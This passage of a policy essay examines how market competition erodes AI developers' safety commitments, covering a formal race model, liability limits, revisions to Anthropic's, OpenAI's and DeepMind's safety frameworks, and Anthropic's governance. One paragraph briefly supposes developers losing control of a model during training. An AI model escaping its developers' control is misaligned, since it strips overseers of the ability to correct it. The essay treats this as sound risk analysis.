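Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described the danger of such pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random from 0 to *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus *s*, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

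Suppose none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same safety level *s*. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by *des*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases, which lowers its expected payoff by *d*/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), so safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity, *e*, rises. If *μ*/(*ne*) is above 1, every team chooses full safety.

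If everyone knows every team's capabilities, only the leader's lead over the second team matters. With full enmity, the second team would give up all its safety to win, so the highest safety level the leader can keep without losing equals its lead. With less enmity, that level is the lead divided by the enmity, *e*. The table gives the average chance of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| Teams | Full enmity, nothing known | Full enmity, everything known | Half enmity, nothing known | Half enmity, everything known |
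|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in this model because a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. The percentages depend on invented values, so only the direction of the changes is useful. Even that can vary. Armstrong and colleagues found cases in which adding a team did not increase the danger.

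The result about leads applies well to a price war. A developer's lead over its rivals lets it charge more and gives it time for testing or delay, and competition has reduced that lead to weeks or a few months. Developers also know a lot about one another's capabilities, because they can buy and test rivals' models. A serious third competitor such as SpaceXAI would make the race more crowded.

Other assumptions fit the AI market badly. The model assumes a single winner, but customers can split their spending and the developer in second place can still make money. It also counts only the winner's safety, although every developer that sells a dangerous AI system adds to the risk. Finally, it treats safety purely as lost speed, which describes a pause or a month of testing fairly well, but a classifier that adds 1 percent to computing costs barely slows a developer down. If self-improving AI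 gave the first developer a permanent lead, the single-winner assumption would become much more realistic, and developers would have more reason to give up safety for speed than a price war alone gives them.

### When markets and liability reward safety

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators set minimum standards. These incentives fail when customers can't judge safety, when the harm falls on other people, or when the harm is too large or too hard to trace for a court to make the company pay for it.

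In the retention dispute, market pressure favored protecting customers' data and worked against catching hackers who attack other people. Customers could easily see the risk to their own data and acted on it, but they had no similar reason to pay for protecting others.

Liability could correct this for moderate harms. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most $2 billion. A safeguard that costs $3 billion a year and removes the risk would be well worth its cost to the world, but not to the developer's shareholders. Insurance can't easily make up the difference. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might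 not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Askell and colleagues conclude that developers may need to cooperate where these incentives fail. They argue that a developer is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same, shares in the benefits, would share in the harm if cooperation broke down, loses little if a rival cheats and gains little by cheating itself. All developers would suffer from a catastrophe whatever their prices, but when they compete on price and customers can switch easily, each gains more by cheating and loses more if a rival cheats.

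### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was meant to set out in advance what the company would do when safety became expensive. Its provisions on competitors have changed considerably.

| Version | If safeguards fall behind | How competitors can change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay release | Only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly |
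| October 2024 | Add interim protections, restrict the model or pause training | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause alone | Some measures become recommendations for the whole industry |

The company also made a narrower change in May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4. Its next level of security no longer had to withstand threats from sophisticated insiders. Opus 4 was the first model it released under that level.

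The February 2026 revision separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought every frontier developer should do. It added regular risk reports and a public plan for safety work. Anthropic said it would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. When leads last only weeks, it will seldom be clear that Anthropic is ahead, so competition can keep this commitment from taking effect even if the policy doesn't change.

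Critics see this as a weakening of the commitment. The original policy was valuable because it bound Anthropic before the costs were known, and the company loosened it as those costs became imminent. Karpf's objection that Anthropic can revise its proposals when they get in the way applies especially strongly here. New reporting requirements don't replace a promise to stop, because a company can publicly and accurately report a serious risk and still carry on.

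Anthropic replies that acting alone achieves little. Jared Kaplan told Time that it made no sense for the company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead. Amodei takes a similar position on pacing, where Anthropic has committed to only one step by itself, embedded evaluators. When OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic told Axios that it saw no current need to do the same.

Whether that reply is right depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance a year of losing control of a model during training. The chance that at least one does is 4.9 percent, and it falls to 3.9 percent if one developer stops. Stopping alone helps in this case, provided the others don't speed up in response. Now suppose the danger comes from customers' misuse, Anthropic serves a third of the market, and its safeguards make each use of its models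 half as risky as a use of a rival's. If Anthropic leaves and its customers switch to rivals, total risk rises by 20 percent. The company's argument is therefore much stronger when applied to withdrawing a product than to pausing a dangerous training run.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar escape clauses. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says more generally that its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

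Within about six months of Anthropic's October 2024 revision, all three policies allowed a developer to weaken its safeguards in response to competitors' conduct. Loosened commitments can apparently spread as fast as strict ones, though each company could have had the idea independently. The clauses also create a risk of a chain reaction, because if a fourth developer releases a dangerous model at a low price and without safeguards, all three would have grounds to relax their own, and losing customers to the fourth would give them a motive.

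A developer that says "I will if you will" is more believable than one that promises to bear any loss, and agreements often begin with such conditional promises. They require a clear way to tell whether the others have met the condition, but the policies leave the developer to decide that for itself, at a time when it may be losing sales.

### Who could protect a costly measure

Since November 2026, Anthropic has also had public shareholders, who may dislike safety measures that lose customers. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a shareholder would struggle to show that its directors broke the law by withholding a dangerous model, but that status doesn't oblige them to withhold it. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how directors balance profit against the public purpose, so the people a catastrophe would harm have no right to sue on those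 grounds.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power because it can elect a majority of the board. If directors abandoned an important safeguard, the trust could replace the ones it chose. But the trustees don't run the company from day to day, and they would have to know about the decision and care enough to act. The founders would need employees' support to overrule the trust. Employees might defend the mission, but they also own shares, so they lose money when the share price falls.

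The founders' 50.1 percent of the votes is the strongest barrier against outside shareholders. Anthropic explains in the prospectus that these votes come from a single special share with no claim on profits, so the founders would keep control even if they sold or gave away their ordinary shares. However, they could use that control to drop a safety measure as easily as to keep one.

None of these arrangements stops customers from leaving, and customers have done more than shareholders to change Anthropic's safeguards so far. The company softened its retention rule about two months before it sold shares to the public. In February, when it was still private and had the trust in place, it gave up its general promise to pause alone.
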